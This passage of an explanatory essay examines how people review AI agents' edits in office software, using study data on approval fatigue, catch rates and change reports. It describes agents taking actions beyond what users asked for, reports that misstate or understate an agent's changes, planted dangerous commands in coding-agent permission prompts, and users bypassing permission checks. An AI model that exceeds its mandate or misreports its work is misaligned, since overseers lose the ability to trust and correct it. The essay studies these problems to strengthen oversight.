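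Google's announcement gives no reason for keeping Gemini's suggestions private. Keeping them private addresses the disclosure risk that led Microsoft to add its exception in Word, and Google does this regardless of where the information came from.

### What Microsoft's usage figures show

Microsoft supported its April announcement with figures for the previous month.

| Increase in | Word | Excel | PowerPoint |
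|---|---|---|---|
| Tries per user per week | 52% | 67% | 11% |
| Retention of new users | 11% | 50% | 36% |
| Share of ratings that were thumbs up | 21% | 65% | 25% |

These increases are large, and they matter because an assistant can't save people time if they stop using it, and edits don't improve a document while they wait for approval. If the figures are representative, people prefer the new Copilot to the old one.

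The three measures don't show whether the new Copilot's edits are more accurate. A user who gets a bad result and asks again has made two tries, so some of the extra use could come from people correcting mistakes. Ratings can miss errors because people usually give them soon after the edit. The manager would probably give a thumbs up to a nine-page policy with current dates, and her colleague wouldn't find the missing exemption until three weeks later. A bad edit that nobody notices doesn't lower any of the three measures.

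The percentages are also hard to interpret because Microsoft doesn't give the starting rates. A 65% rise in Excel's thumbs-up rate could be from 20% to 33%, still a minority of ratings, or from 50% to more than 82%.

The figures also don't isolate the effect of direct editing from that of other changes. Microsoft says the models had improved a lot over the previous year and Copilot had gained new abilities in each application. The new version was also the default, which by itself would lead more people to try it. Results varied widely between applications too. PowerPoint also got direct editing, but its tries per user rose by only 11%, so something other than the timing of edits must account for much of the difference between applications.

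The April figures compare a new product with an older and weaker one, so they can't show which design leaves people with better documents. To test that, Microsoft could give two groups of users the same model and tools, hold the edits for approval in one group, and apply them at once in the other. It could then count the errors left in the files a month later, but it would also need to count the good edits that people in the approval group never got round to accepting.

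## How much work is it to review each edit?

People leave good edits unaccepted partly because reviewing them takes effort. A reviewer has to find the edit, read it in context, check it against a source, decide what to do with it, and return to their own work. The time each step takes varies from edit to edit. The manager can read the new date given for the old agreement in a couple of seconds, but she has to find the agreement to confirm it. The deletion of the exemption takes longer to read, because she has to work out whom the deleted sentence covers and whether the exemption also appears elsewhere in the policy.

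Under propose-and-accept, the software helps the manager find most of the edits by marking each suggestion and usually offering a button that jumps to the next one. The design requires the manager to click, but it can't make them read the passage or look up the date.

Under apply-then-report, the manager doesn't have to do any of this before the edits take effect. If anyone is going to check them, though, most of the work remains, and some of it may be harder. A change report that links to every changed passage makes the edits easy to find. If the report only lists "condensed section 4", she has to open the version history and compare the two texts herself. The design removes only the work of deciding about good edits, because she can leave them alone. In the policy, she would need to act on only two of the 30 edits, but she would first have to work out which two.

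The more often a user has to stop to review edits, the more effort she spends getting back to her own work. Reviewing 30 pending suggestions in one sitting interrupts her once, while an agent that pauses after each edit could interrupt her 30 times. If a colleague finds an error three weeks later, she has to stop again, and by then she has probably forgotten the details.

Reviewing can still be easier than doing the job by hand. *Editing with AI* (2025) compared three ways for doctors to answer patients' questions: writing the answer themselves, editing an AI draft, or telling the AI how to change its draft. Doctors rated writing the most demanding and instructing the AI the least. When they worked with AI drafts, their effort went into reviewing and correcting the text.

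### Thirty edits in minutes

Suppose the manager reviews the 18 cuts and 12 date changes one by one. The times here are assumptions, chosen to show how the parts add up. She needs four seconds to reach each edit. A cut then takes her 40 seconds to read, 20 to check and 10 to decide on. A date change takes 10 seconds to read, 45 to check and five to decide on. Afterwards she needs a minute to return to her own work.

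She could instead review the edits in groups, looking up all the dates together and reading the cuts section by section, with three cuts in each of the six sections. Or she could read the agent's report and spot-check six edits, though each would take longer to find because the report doesn't link to the edits.

| Minutes spent on | One by one | In groups | Report and six spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|
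| Reading the report | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Finding the edits | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading them in context | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Checking them against a source | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| Deciding | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Returning to her own work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **36** | **25** | **11** |
| Edits examined | 30 | 30 | 6 |

The report and spot checks save 25 minutes compared with the full review, but only because the manager never looks at 24 of the edits. Each edit she does examine takes 1.8 minutes instead of 1.2, making this the slowest method per edit. If she picks the six at random, she has a one-in-five chance of seeing the cut that removed the exemption and a 37% chance of seeing at least one of the two bad edits.

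This saving doesn't depend on when the edits take effect. She could spot-check six pending suggestions, accept all 30, and finish in about the same 11 minutes. She could also examine all 30 edits after the agent had applied them, which would take at least 36 minutes and probably longer if she had to search for them. People are likely to do different amounts of checking under the two designs, but checking any one edit properly takes about the same work in both.

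Checking against sources takes 15 of the 36 minutes. If she skips it, the review takes 21 minutes and the software records the same decisions. These times don't measure whether she would recognise a bad edit after reading it.

Reviewers spend most of a full review on edits that turn out to be fine. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) examined edits that people propose to posts on a question-and-answer site for programmers. Reviewers eventually accept about 84% of these edits, but every one has to go through human review. The study therefore looks for ways to skip low-risk edits while still sending most of the problematic ones to reviewers. In the policy, 28 of the 30 edits are good, and the manager spends roughly 33 minutes checking them. But one of the two bad edits is a date change, which looks low-risk and could skip review.

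### How long people take over a suggestion

There are few direct measurements of how long people take to review an AI edit. In *Functional Flexibility in Generative AI Interfaces*, Lehmann and Buschek (2024) asked ten people to write a blog post about growing tomatoes. The writers could select a passage and ask an AI to extend, summarise or translate it, and the AI replied in a comment beside the text. They took a median of 1.17 seconds per word to accept a reply and 0.87 seconds per word to reject one, although a figure caption in the paper describes acceptances as faster. The average reply was 53 words long, so at these rates a typical acceptance would take about 62 seconds and a rejection about 46. Rejecting may be quicker because one obvious fault is enough reason to reject a reply.

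Individual decisions took from less than a tenth of a second per word to more than a minute. Lehmann and Buschek built their prototype in 2021 with much weaker language models than today's, which probably affected how often people found an obvious fault. A rate per word also doesn't work for very short edits. At 1.17 seconds per word, the manager would approve the new date of the old agreement in about a second, which is too little time to look at the agreement.

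*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) gives a rougher figure for email. People answering emails with AI suggestions spent a median of 6.9 minutes on each email and accepted about nine suggestions on average. That is around 45 seconds per accepted suggestion, including time spent reading the email and writing their own text. The policy example assumes about 70 seconds per edit, which seems reasonable for a document that other people will rely on.

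A suggestion can also wait a long time before anyone reviews it. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) gave 30 people in 14 teams a shared editor for a week. Its AI agents put their suggestions in comments and never changed the text directly. Accepted suggestions had waited 20 minutes on average, but the waits ranged from under a second to almost 23 hours.

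Much of this variation depended on who had requested the suggestion. People took an average of 1.9 minutes to accept suggestions they had requested themselves, and 59.6 minutes to accept those a teammate had requested. In some teams, members worked at different times, so a suggestion could wait until the next person opened the document. These waiting times are a poor measure of effort, since a suggestion might wait an hour and then take ten seconds to judge.

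The averages also leave out every suggestion that nobody accepted. Agents that worked through a whole document added 376 comments, and the logs record only 16 accepted suggestions from comments that an agent had started. Some comments may not have offered any text to accept. But Lehmann and colleagues report that people ignored some comments when there were too many, and one participant complained that an agent had left them all over the document. If the manager's 30 suggestions appeared in the shared policy, her colleagues might well assume they were hers to deal with.

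### Seeing where a change will land

*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes close to directly comparing the two designs. Its tool, SemanticCommit, adds new information to a list of statements, such as the facts an AI assistant has stored about its user. A new fact may contradict several old ones, so the tool offers two ways to start. "Check for Conflicts" highlights statements the new fact might affect and changes nothing. "Make Change" also looks for conflicts, but proposes rewrites for the user to review. The researchers compared the tool with Canvas, a document editor inside OpenAI's ChatGPT, which applied its changes automatically.

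Twelve people used both tools, for 15 minutes each. They worked with two lists of 30 items, one the design document for a game set on Mars and the other an AI assistant's memory of a student's finances. Participants had to add three new pieces of information to a list, one at a time, and change only the items that conflicted with the new information.

Participants took 38% longer with SemanticCommit than with Canvas, averaging 5 minutes 41 seconds compared with 4 minutes 7 seconds, a statistically significant difference. They also made 67% more edits, 5.8 on average compared with 3.5, and triggered most of them one at a time. Five people ran out of time on one of the additions with SemanticCommit, and four did with Canvas.

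The researchers had expected the reviewing to feel like more work. Yet when participants rated each tool straight after using it, their scores for mental demand, hurry, effort and frustration did not differ significantly. Vaithilingam and colleagues suggest that having more control made up for the extra effort of manual review. This is plausible, since several participants described Canvas as unpredictable and found it frustrating to keep rewording their requests. But with only 12 participants, a moderate difference in workload could easily go undetected, so the result doesn't establish that the two tools were equally demanding.

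Six of the 12 participants always began with "Check for Conflicts", because they wanted to see where a change would apply before editing anything. Five of these six then made their changes item by item, although the tool could rewrite everything at once. One said the check kept them in control and saved them from scrolling through the whole document. Another five participants always began with "Make Change" and dealt with the results afterwards. One of them found the confirmation steps excessive when there were few conflicts.

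Checking for conflicts separates finding them from editing the text, and finding them can take the most work. The researchers note that finding every conflict with one new fact by hand could easily take ten minutes, even in lists this short. For the policy, a similar check could highlight each passage the agent planned to cut while the old text was still intact. The manager would see the exemption among them and could protect it before the agent wrote any replacement.

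However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reviewing first. SemanticCommit had a specialised conflict detector and explained why it had flagged each item. Canvas found no conflicts in 18 cases and drastically changed the document in eight. People must have preferred SemanticCommit partly because it did the job better. Adding facts to a list is also a different task from shortening a policy.

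In two other studies, people approved a plan or a summary before the agent made its edits. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested plan approval in Excel with 24 people, who created budgets and schedules or analysed data to choose a holiday or a film. With a plan, they needed fewer rounds of corrections to the finished workbook (1.4 on average instead of 2.2), but the whole task took longer. Only ten of the 24 changed the first plan, and the finished workbooks were similar with or without a plan. *NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2026) had 20 developers modify code with a tool that showed them a plain-language summary of each change to approve first. It compared this with a simpler version of the tool, in which the developers mostly gave the AI direct instructions. Their workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the two versions.

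| Study | What people could see before the edit | Average time with it | Average time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | Items that might conflict | 5.7 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| Kumar and colleagues | A plan of the task | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Tang and colleagues | A summary of the code change | 20.9 minutes | 19.3 minutes (difference not significant) |

In all three studies, tasks took about a minute and a half longer with the preview. The similarity is probably a coincidence, given how different the tasks were. The figures cover the whole task, because none of the studies timed the checking separately.

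Users also still need to check the result after seeing a preview. After the tool changed the code, the developers' most common next step was to inspect how the updated summary matched it.

### Many small suggestions or a few large ones

However short a suggestion is, the user needs time to reach it and decide on it. In the one-by-one example, this time averages 12 seconds per suggestion, or six minutes for 30 suggestions. If the agent split the same changes into 90 suggestions and the average stayed the same, this would take 18 minutes, even though the user would have no more new wording to read.

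Larger suggestions reduce this work but make each decision harder, because one suggestion can contain both good and bad edits. Suppose the manager can only accept or reject each of her seven groups as a whole. The bad date is in a group of 12, and the lost exemption is in a group of three. She can't safely accept either group, so she has to reject 13 good edits along with the two bad ones.

Earlier research on email replies, cited by Lehmann and Buschek, found a similar trade-off. Suggesting one sentence at a time was more demanding for writers than suggesting a whole message, but gave them a greater sense of agency.

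In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a practical step size for an AI agent in Excel. They first gave eight people an agent that paused after each step. The participants found very small steps verbose and disruptive, and steps that bundled many operations hard to verify. The finished agent, Pista, pauses when it changes data or a calculation, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It bundles the minor operations needed to reach each of those points.

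Pista also shows the user the formula behind a change. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user checks the formula and its range. The earlier version would have highlighted all 500 cells. Checking the formula works because the 500 changes follow one rule. The policy's 12 dates look similar, but each may depend on a different document. Approving "bring all dates up to 2026" as a single rule would save time but let through the wrong date for the old agreement.

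Sixteen people then compared Pista with an agent that applied its changes and summarised them. They completed about the same share of the work with each. But with Pista they could correct a single step, and their prompts averaged 13 words instead of 28. Writing corrections also takes effort, although Sabouri and colleagues didn't report how long people spent reviewing.

Grouping similar edits also reduces switching between problems. In *REVA* (2025), instructors who checked AI-written feedback on students' programs preferred to review similar issues in batches for this reason, but they found the existing automatic groups too coarse. For prose, *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) tests whether language models can tell which neighbouring small revisions belong together, and whether they do this better than simple rules based on the structure of the text.

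More detail can make the important edits harder to find. Two experts rated the summaries that Tang and colleagues used, and the most detailed version in paragraph form scored lowest for making important changes stand out because it contained so many insertions, deletions and small rewordings. A policy document with every moved comma marked would have the same problem.

The buttons also affect how much work it takes to reject an edit. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that when an AI tool offers a batch of suggestions with one question at the end, accepting everything takes one click, while accepting only some takes an evaluation and an action for each item. In an editor that works this way, the manager would need 30 actions to keep 28 edits and reject two. If she could reject the two and then accept the rest together, she would need three actions, though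 she would still have to read all 30 edits to know which two to reject.

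## Do people judge the edits they approve?

Suppose the manager accepts 28 of her 30 suggestions and rejects the other two. The application can record those decisions, but not whether she read the edits first. Vendors face the same limit when they publish an approval rate, the share of edits or actions that people accept.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers approve edits without judging them. If an agent proposes 100 edits, seven of them bad, and a reviewer approves 93, she may have rejected all seven bad edits, or she may have rejected seven good ones and approved every bad one. Even an approval rate of 100% could come from a careful reviewer whose agent made no mistakes.

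Working out a catch rate, the share of bad edits that reviewers reject, requires knowing which edits are bad. That rate then has to be compared with the share of good edits they reject, because a reviewer who rejected seven of the 100 edits at random, without reading any, would catch 7% of the bad ones on average. If people are judging the edits, they should reject bad ones much more often than good ones.

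Researchers measure this by planting errors and counting how many get through. The studies closest to office editing involve students revising a proposal and professionals adapting an email. Others tested pilots, programmers and people supervising an AI agent's tasks, so their results apply less directly to document editing.

### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

Tao and colleagues, at Cornell University and the University of Vienna, ran a randomised experiment in a data science course. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, then produced eight suggestions for each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flaws were:

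- an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references
- an irrelevant source of data
- an illogical interpretation of possible results
- a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

The researchers checked 152 of the suggestions, and 147 matched the design. Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. One group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

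| | Selection only | Selection with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Catch rate | 35% | 59% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who only had to choose rejected 35% of the flawed suggestions and 19% of the sound ones, a gap of 16 percentage points. They were judging to some extent, but not very well. Among students who had to give reasons, the gap was 45 points. They accepted fewer suggestions with each of the four flaws than the first group did. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86%, compared with 81%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

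A third group used a design closer to the usual chatbot, in which they could accept all the suggestions, reject all of them or accept some. Because of a configuration error, students who chose "some" could select only one suggestion, so the researchers couldn't compare how this group handled sound and flawed suggestions. The initial choice was still valid, and 20 of the 62 students (32%) accepted everything.

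That is almost the same as the 31% who accepted everything when they had to decide on each suggestion separately, so the extra clicks did not make accepting everything less common. Students in the selection-only group who accepted all eight suggestions took a median of 53 seconds, less than seven seconds per suggestion, while the rest of the group took about two minutes.

Requiring students to give a reason probably made them less likely to accept flawed suggestions, although the evidence is borderline. Many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "extra evidence always nice", or repeated the AI's claims about the benefits. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the reason "Not really necessary".

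Some students also rejected bad suggestions for the wrong reasons, and a catch rate counts those rejections as successes too. Of those who turned down the invented theory, 14 mentioned that it might be false, while 18 objected only that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Those 18 might have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

It isn't clear why written reasons helped. Writing takes time, which may have led students to read more closely, and students may have taken the request as a hint that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues argue that a hint can't be the whole explanation, since students didn't become more suspicious of sound suggestions. The exercise was also ungraded, so students had little incentive to work hard on their reasons.

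Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. The 65% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people accept bad edits in ordinary work. The 24-point difference between the groups is more useful, because both groups saw the same proportion of flawed suggestions.

### Warning, verifying and auditing

InkSync, the editor that Laban and colleagues built in 2023, directs attention to particular edits instead of asking for a reason. It warns the author when a suggestion would add new information to the document. The author can then accept the suggestion, dismiss it, or choose to verify it using web searches that InkSync offers. Later, an auditor can use a separate screen to find and check all the AI-written text that remains.

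The researchers tested this by having 35 people adapt a travel email for a particular reader and destination. They chose Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia because the mostly American participants were unlikely to know them well. They instructed the language model to include subtle factual errors in every other reply, so that about half of its edits were inaccurate. Participants edited one email without the warnings and one with them, then audited an email from an earlier task.

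| Help available | Inaccurate edits prevented or detected |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Warnings and verification | 44% |
| Warnings and verification, then an audit | 73% |

Warnings nearly doubled the share of errors people caught, but people still missed more than half. In their introduction, Laban and colleagues describe this as a 44% reduction in the inaccurate edits people accepted, but the number accepted per email fell by about a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.7. Participants also all seem to have used the version without warnings first, so practice or growing suspicion may explain some of the improvement.

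Verifying an edit took 44 seconds on average, and participants verified only about two of the six edits suggested per email. This may be the main reason so many errors survived. The audit helped a good deal, although the 73% includes errors that an auditor marked as incorrect after they were in the text.

In the manager's policy, InkSync should flag the new date of the old agreement because it is new information, but it would not warn about the lost exemption, which adds nothing to the document. InkSync also relied on the language model to identify new information in its own edits, so the warnings are only as reliable as the model. Models have improved a lot since 2023, but people may find it harder to stay alert for errors that have become rare.

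### Pilots who agreed to more than they expected

Trained professionals also consent to things they would refuse if they understood them. In Olson and Sarter's experiment on management by consent, 30 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each scenario contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is impossible or inappropriate, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the instruction in an unexpected way.

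Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the readings they expect to change instead of scanning all their instruments. In some aircraft, changing the landing runway also deletes the altitude restrictions already in the flight computer, and pilots often don't notice because they have no reason to check them.

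The manager is in much the same position. She asked for a shorter policy and current dates, so she will check the length and the dates. One of the agent's cuts also takes away a right from some of her staff, which she didn't ask for and isn't looking for. The marked suggestion doesn't show that this cut differs in kind from the other 17.

People may look in the right place and still miss an error. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with evidence of an error failed to see it. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers, as a column of changed cells in a spreadsheet often is.

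General suspicion of automation seems to be of little use to reviewers who don't know what to check. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots with low trust in the automation were worse at detecting conflicts, as were those with high trust in air traffic control.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

The largest figures come from coding, where an agent may ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user decides whether the action is safe, rather than whether a paragraph is correct. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

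Anthropic attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people have to approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. The rate alone doesn't prove this, and the company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but this doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans than in other requests, because they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

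Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% caught the command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

These figures warrant caution because Anthropic published them to support replacing the prompts with its own automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The testers who saw more than 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would explain some of the decline. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, so it seems unlikely that 86% would have approved the commands if most had been reading the prompts.

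Programmers report similar behavior. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people are reluctant to admit carelessness.

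More than three-quarters of the same practitioners said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly every request in a document is to write or delete, though, so singling these out would help an office worker less. Time pressure could override caution altogether. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read any of it.

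Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. If a manager accepts 200 suggestions in a row because she is busy, software that learns from its users shouldn't treat this as evidence that she wants the next 200 applied without her approval.

### People outside software

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people with no professional software background, who were more like ordinary office workers. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages, spending money and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

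One group approved or refused every action, and another left the decisions to an AI reviewer. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

Yan's figures imply that people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while those who set rules blocked about 40%. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision until the agent asked. They often said yes when it did. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

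The table compares how people did in four of these studies when they decided case by case without special help.

| Study | What people judged | How much of it was bad | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | An agent's everyday actions | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Tao and colleagues | Suggestions for their own proposals | 4 of 8 | 35% |
| Laban and colleagues | AI edits to an email | About half | 23% |
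| Anthropic | Commands in a coding session | 1 per session | 14% |

The rate was lowest in the study where bad cases were rarest, and the manager's policy, with two bad edits in 30, is closer to that study than to the others. But the tasks differ too much to attribute the low rate to rarity alone. People in Yan's study could recognise an unwanted action just by remembering what they had asked for, while someone has to check a claim about Madagascar or a date in a policy to find out that it is wrong.

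### Why attention slips

Accept-all buttons may lead fewer people to approve edits unread than is often assumed. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, nearly as many students accepted everything without such a button as with one. The button may mainly save clicks for people who have already decided not to read the edits.

Fluent writing also makes an edit look correct. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an AI that completed their sentences. The researchers had given the AI a one-sided view. One participant said they began to believe the AI because its vocabulary and phrasing sounded like those of someone who had researched the topic. Section 4 of the policy probably reads better after the agent's cut, because a paragraph usually reads better without exceptions.

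A run of good suggestions lowers attention further. Two participants told Bhat and colleagues that they read the suggestions in full at first. After about the fourth sentence, one of them began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. That change took only a few minutes, and the model was an older one that completed sentences and didn't edit finished text. An office worker may see months of good edits before a serious mistake.

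Accepting every edit without looking makes some sense. If 28 of 30 edits are good, someone who does this makes the right decision 93% of the time and saves half an hour. They save the time immediately, while an error such as a missing exemption is discovered weeks later or never. Because people rarely find out about the bad edits they approved, they have little chance to learn that they should have read more carefully.

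Some participants also felt in control because they could change the text later. One admitted drifting from a neutral position but was comfortable with it because "I can always change it". Knowing they can correct an edit later may make people less careful when they accept it, even if they never go back to it. The manager could likewise skim a change report, believing that undo is always available.

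*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people agree with an AI's answer more often if they see it before forming their own. A pending suggestion always presents the agent's answer first, so the manager sees a shorter section 4 before she has thought about what the section needs to contain. The paper also points out that people who use an agent have to supervise it while trying to get their own work done.

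### What the remedies cost

Adding friction means deliberately making approval slower or harder so that people think before they agree. Written reasons are the best-tested example here. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who wrote reasons took a median of 297 seconds over the eight suggestions, while those who didn't write reasons took 121. The difference is about 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, writing reasons for 30 suggestions would add roughly 11 minutes to the manager's review, lengthening it from 36 minutes to 47.

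If her catch rate also rose by 24 points, she would catch about 0.5 more bad edits on average. That could justify the 11 minutes if the edit is the lost exemption, but not if it is a misplaced comma. The estimate is probably too high, because the students wrote only eight reasons in a single session. By the twentieth edit of the third document that week, the manager might well be typing "clearer" every time without considering the edit.

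Asking more specific questions about fewer edits would probably work better. Tao and colleagues suggest prompts about what to evaluate, by which criteria and with what evidence. For a changed date, the application could ask which document the new date comes from, and the manager would have to find the old agreement to answer. For a deletion, it could ask whether the passage grants anyone a right or an exception. The usefulness of these questions still depends on what the reviewer knows. A new employee might read the exemption carefully and still not recognise that it is important, and the researchers worry that friction mostly helps people who already know the subject.

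Another option is to have a second reader audit the document. In the InkSync study, an audit raised the share of errors prevented or detected from 44% to 73%, a larger gain than the warnings gave. But it takes another person's time, and an organisation probably wouldn't pay for it on every document. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend organisational measures, such as rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue, but they don't test these measures in their paper.

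The evidence that fewer requests reduce approval fatigue is weak. The people who set rules in Yan's study saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved more of the unwanted actions than either other group would have let through. They didn't reliably save time either, once Yan included the time they spent setting the rules. Fewer prompts may still help over months of use, which the study couldn't test because it simulated a single day.

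A clearer problem with too many prompts is that people turn them off and may end up with no review at all. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that operate a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks already bypassed. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

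Anthropic's remedy is to have software do the approving. In the experiment with paid testers, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of the commands that the check missed. In October 2026, the company announced it would make this check the default in most Claude apps for individuals and teams.

However, the check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. As Anthropic originally described it, the system allowed edits to files inside a coding project without examining them, because programmers could review them later through version control. Such a check might stop an agent from sending the policy to a stranger, but its criteria would not cover a shorter section 4.

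An organisation could test its own reviewers the way these experiments did. The application would occasionally insert a known bad edit among an agent's real suggestions and record whether the reviewer rejected it. This would measure how often reviewers catch bad edits in real documents under real deadlines, and the application would promptly tell them when they missed one. It would have to remove every planted edit before it reached the file. The organisation should tell staff about the practice in advance, since people who discover it by accident could reasonably feel tricked.

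## What gets noticed after the edits are in place?

Under apply-then-report, an edit takes effect without anyone having to decide on it, and a bad edit stays in force until someone notices it. A reviewer can also miss a bad edit under propose-and-accept, but has to accept it before it takes effect. If an edit removes the exemption from the policy and the manager does nothing, the exemption is lost under apply-then-report but stays under propose-and-accept.

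This advantage of pending suggestions applies only to edits that nobody has accepted or rejected. If she accepts all 30 without reading them, the exemption is still removed, and she may be less likely to look again because she considers the document reviewed.

### Four conditions for catching an applied edit

For a change report to lead someone to a bad edit before it does harm, four things have to go right:

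- The report is complete, which means that it covers the bad edit in enough detail for a reader to find it.
- Someone reads the report.
- The reader recognises that the edit is wrong.
- All of this happens before other people rely on the file.

Fairly good odds on each condition can still give poor odds overall. Suppose the report covers the bad edit in enough detail 80% of the time. When it does, someone reads it 70% of the time, half of those readers recognise the error, and 80% of those who recognise it do so in time. With these invented figures, people would catch only about 22% of bad edits in time. Even if someone read every report, the share would rise only to 32%.

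The time available to catch an error depends on how people use the file. The remote working policy may go unopened for a month, or a personnel officer may use it to refuse a request that same afternoon. People can also discover an error through its effects, without any report. An employee hired in 2018 who loses her days at home will probably look for the old rule. But by then someone has already relied on the new one, and restoring the old sentence won't by itself reverse the decision about her.

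The best evidence on whether reports are complete comes from coding. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) compared agents' descriptions of their work with the code they changed. It found high inconsistency in only 1.7% of cases. Some descriptions listed changes the agent hadn't made, and others understated how much it had changed.

That rate is reassuring about serious mismatches, but a report such as "condensed section 4" can be accurate and still leave out what the reader needs. The paper suggests checking whether a description seems too brief for the amount of code changed, and an office application could run a similar check. If the agent changed 30 passages and its report covers four, the application could list the other 26.

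Even a detailed summary is the agent's own account. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents, points out that users can verify such a summary only by checking it against what the agent did.

### What Excel shows after Copilot has edited

Because Copilot in Excel edits workbooks directly, users rely on Excel to show what changed. While Copilot works on a request, Excel highlights the changed cells and marks each changed sheet with a green tab. According to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026), these marks last for Copilot's turn and clear once the user is done. They help the person who made the request, but a colleague who opens the workbook later won't see them.

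The colleague can open the Show Changes pane instead. Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* explains that each entry shows who made the edit, where and when they made it, what changed, and the previous value. Excel groups a bulk edit on one card, which the user has to open to see the individual changes. Since May 2026, Excel for the web has also labelled the cards for changes that collaborators made with Copilot, according to *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026). Collab365's *Excel flags changes made by its Copilot AI* (2026) reported that desktop versions would get the label later, and that the history had previously not identified Copilot's edits as such.

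Excel keeps this history for up to 365 days but can lose it much sooner. Microsoft lists several actions that may empty the pane, including editing the workbook in an older version of Excel and replacing the file. A user can also clear the pane for everyone, and nobody can undo this, although earlier versions of the workbook remain available. Besides the charts, PivotTables and formatting mentioned earlier, the pane leaves out filtering and hiding cells, so it won't show that an agent has hidden a row of costs.

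Users can also ask Copilot to summarise the history, for example by requesting all the changes since Friday that affect the business. Windows Latest's *Microsoft Excel Copilot Canvas feature* (2026) dates this feature to the August 2026 update. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* cautions that Copilot reports only what the history contains. Copilot also has to judge which changes affect the business, so its summary could leave out an important one.

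| Aid | Complete account | Someone looks | Error recognised | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted cells and green tabs | Shows where Copilot made changes | Helps the user who made the request | Little help | Helps if she checks at once |
| Copilot label | Adds that Copilot was involved | Helps colleagues choose which entries to check | May prompt closer checking | No help |
| Change history | Lists most edits to values and formulas | Only if someone opens the pane | Usually shows the previous value | Available later, but doesn't alert anyone |
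| Copilot's summary of the history | Limited by the history and Copilot's selection | Gives people less to read | May explain what a change affects | Only if someone asks in time |

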